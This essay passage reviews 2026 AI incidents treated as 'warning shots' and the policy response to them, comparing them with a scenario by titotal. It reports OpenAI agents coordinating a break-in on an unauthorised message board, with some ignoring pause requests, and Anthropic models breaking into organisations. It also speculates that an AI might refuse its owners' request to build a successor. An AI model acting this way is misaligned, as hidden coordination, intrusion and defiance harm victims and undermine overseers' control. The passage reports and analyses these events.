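OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot". The company locked away the model most responsible, delayed some training and strengthened the barriers around its tests. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's own policies may have required it to pause development of the models temporarily. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused its security tests and its riskier training, then resumed most of this work with new monitoring. Anthropic also called for a way to coordinate the pace of AI development across the industry.

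A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if it ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told a Senate hearing in September, "These are our warning shots." Some senators feared that slowing down would help China, while another doubted that China would let uncontrolled AI agents loose in its own economy (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

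Legislation moved more slowly. In mid-September, the Senate had three AI bills and no timetable for voting on any of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that Lieu still hoped to pass a bill on emergency powers to shut down advanced AI before the new Congress began.

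The response was therefore real but much weaker than the one in titotal's scenario, which ends with a treaty banning most AI development. In that scenario, AIs kill thousands of people, whereas the 2026 incidents did limited damage. Titotal cites the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Chernobyl nuclear accident as events that changed policy for decades, and a deadly AI attack might do the same.

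People may also overlook a warning. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists earlier events that drew little reaction, including the largely automated theft of hundreds of millions of records from nine Mexican government agencies. The essay suggests that people took the July incidents seriously partly because the AI companies themselves said the incidents mattered. Some incidents might never have come to light. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the break-in. An OpenAI team had seen signs of trouble in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related problem in early July didn't understand the significance of those signs. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) cites a researcher's point that companies face less pressure to disclose incidents that harm nobody outside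 them.

None of these models was trying to take over the world. Anthropic found that its models had no goals beyond their assigned tasks. Both companies had weakened the usual safeguards and told the models to break into something. The incidents show that capable AIs can do harmful and foolish things in plain view, before anyone has built a superintelligence. They are very weak evidence of how many future AIs will be hostile or how well those AIs will time an attack.

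OpenAI's agents cast doubt on the assumption that AIs won't coordinate. OpenAI meant them to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms that they organised the attack together on a message board they weren't supposed to have. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, puts the number involved in the break-in at about 700, as Liu reports. When one agent asked the others to hold back while it prepared its next step, they waited. But they also got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause. These agents had much more in common than the rival AIs in titotal's model, so cooperation was probably easier for them.

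Responding successfully to one warning could also make another less likely. If developers train away the crude mistakes that people notice, those that remain will tend to be harder to notice. A participant in the online discussion about learning from failure expected this to continue until only failures that nobody could anticipate were left. People might then take each year without a noticeable failure as proof that AI was safe.

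### Disasters by accident

People can exploit an AI's mistakes only if all four claims are true. An accidental disaster requires only that the AI have a flaw and enough responsibility for the flaw to matter. Nobody has to foresee the mistake, and it could do damage before anyone had time to fix it.

Even a very reliable AI could be dangerous because of its rare mistakes. Suppose an AI that manages power grids makes 10,000 decisions a day, any of which could cause a disaster if wrong, and gets only one in ten million wrong. Over a year, it has about a 31 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster. A person might do worse but couldn't make so many decisions, and other people would have more time to catch the errors.

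Titotal imagines a military drone that obeys its orders to attack only enemy fighters but mistakes a paintball club for soldiers, and a delivery AI that sends a smallpox sample to a food laboratory. Neither system is hostile or especially intelligent. Titotal expects such accidents to act as warning shots too, because the public may not care whether an AI killed people through malice or incompetence.

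More intelligence would prevent many of these accidents, but it could let an AI attempt more dangerous things. The OpenAI agents were skilled enough to break into another company but wrong about what they would gain from it. A system that was very good at engineering but poor at strategy might design a more powerful successor that didn't share its goals, repeating the mistake people had made with it. If it understood this risk, it might refuse to build the successor even if its owners asked.
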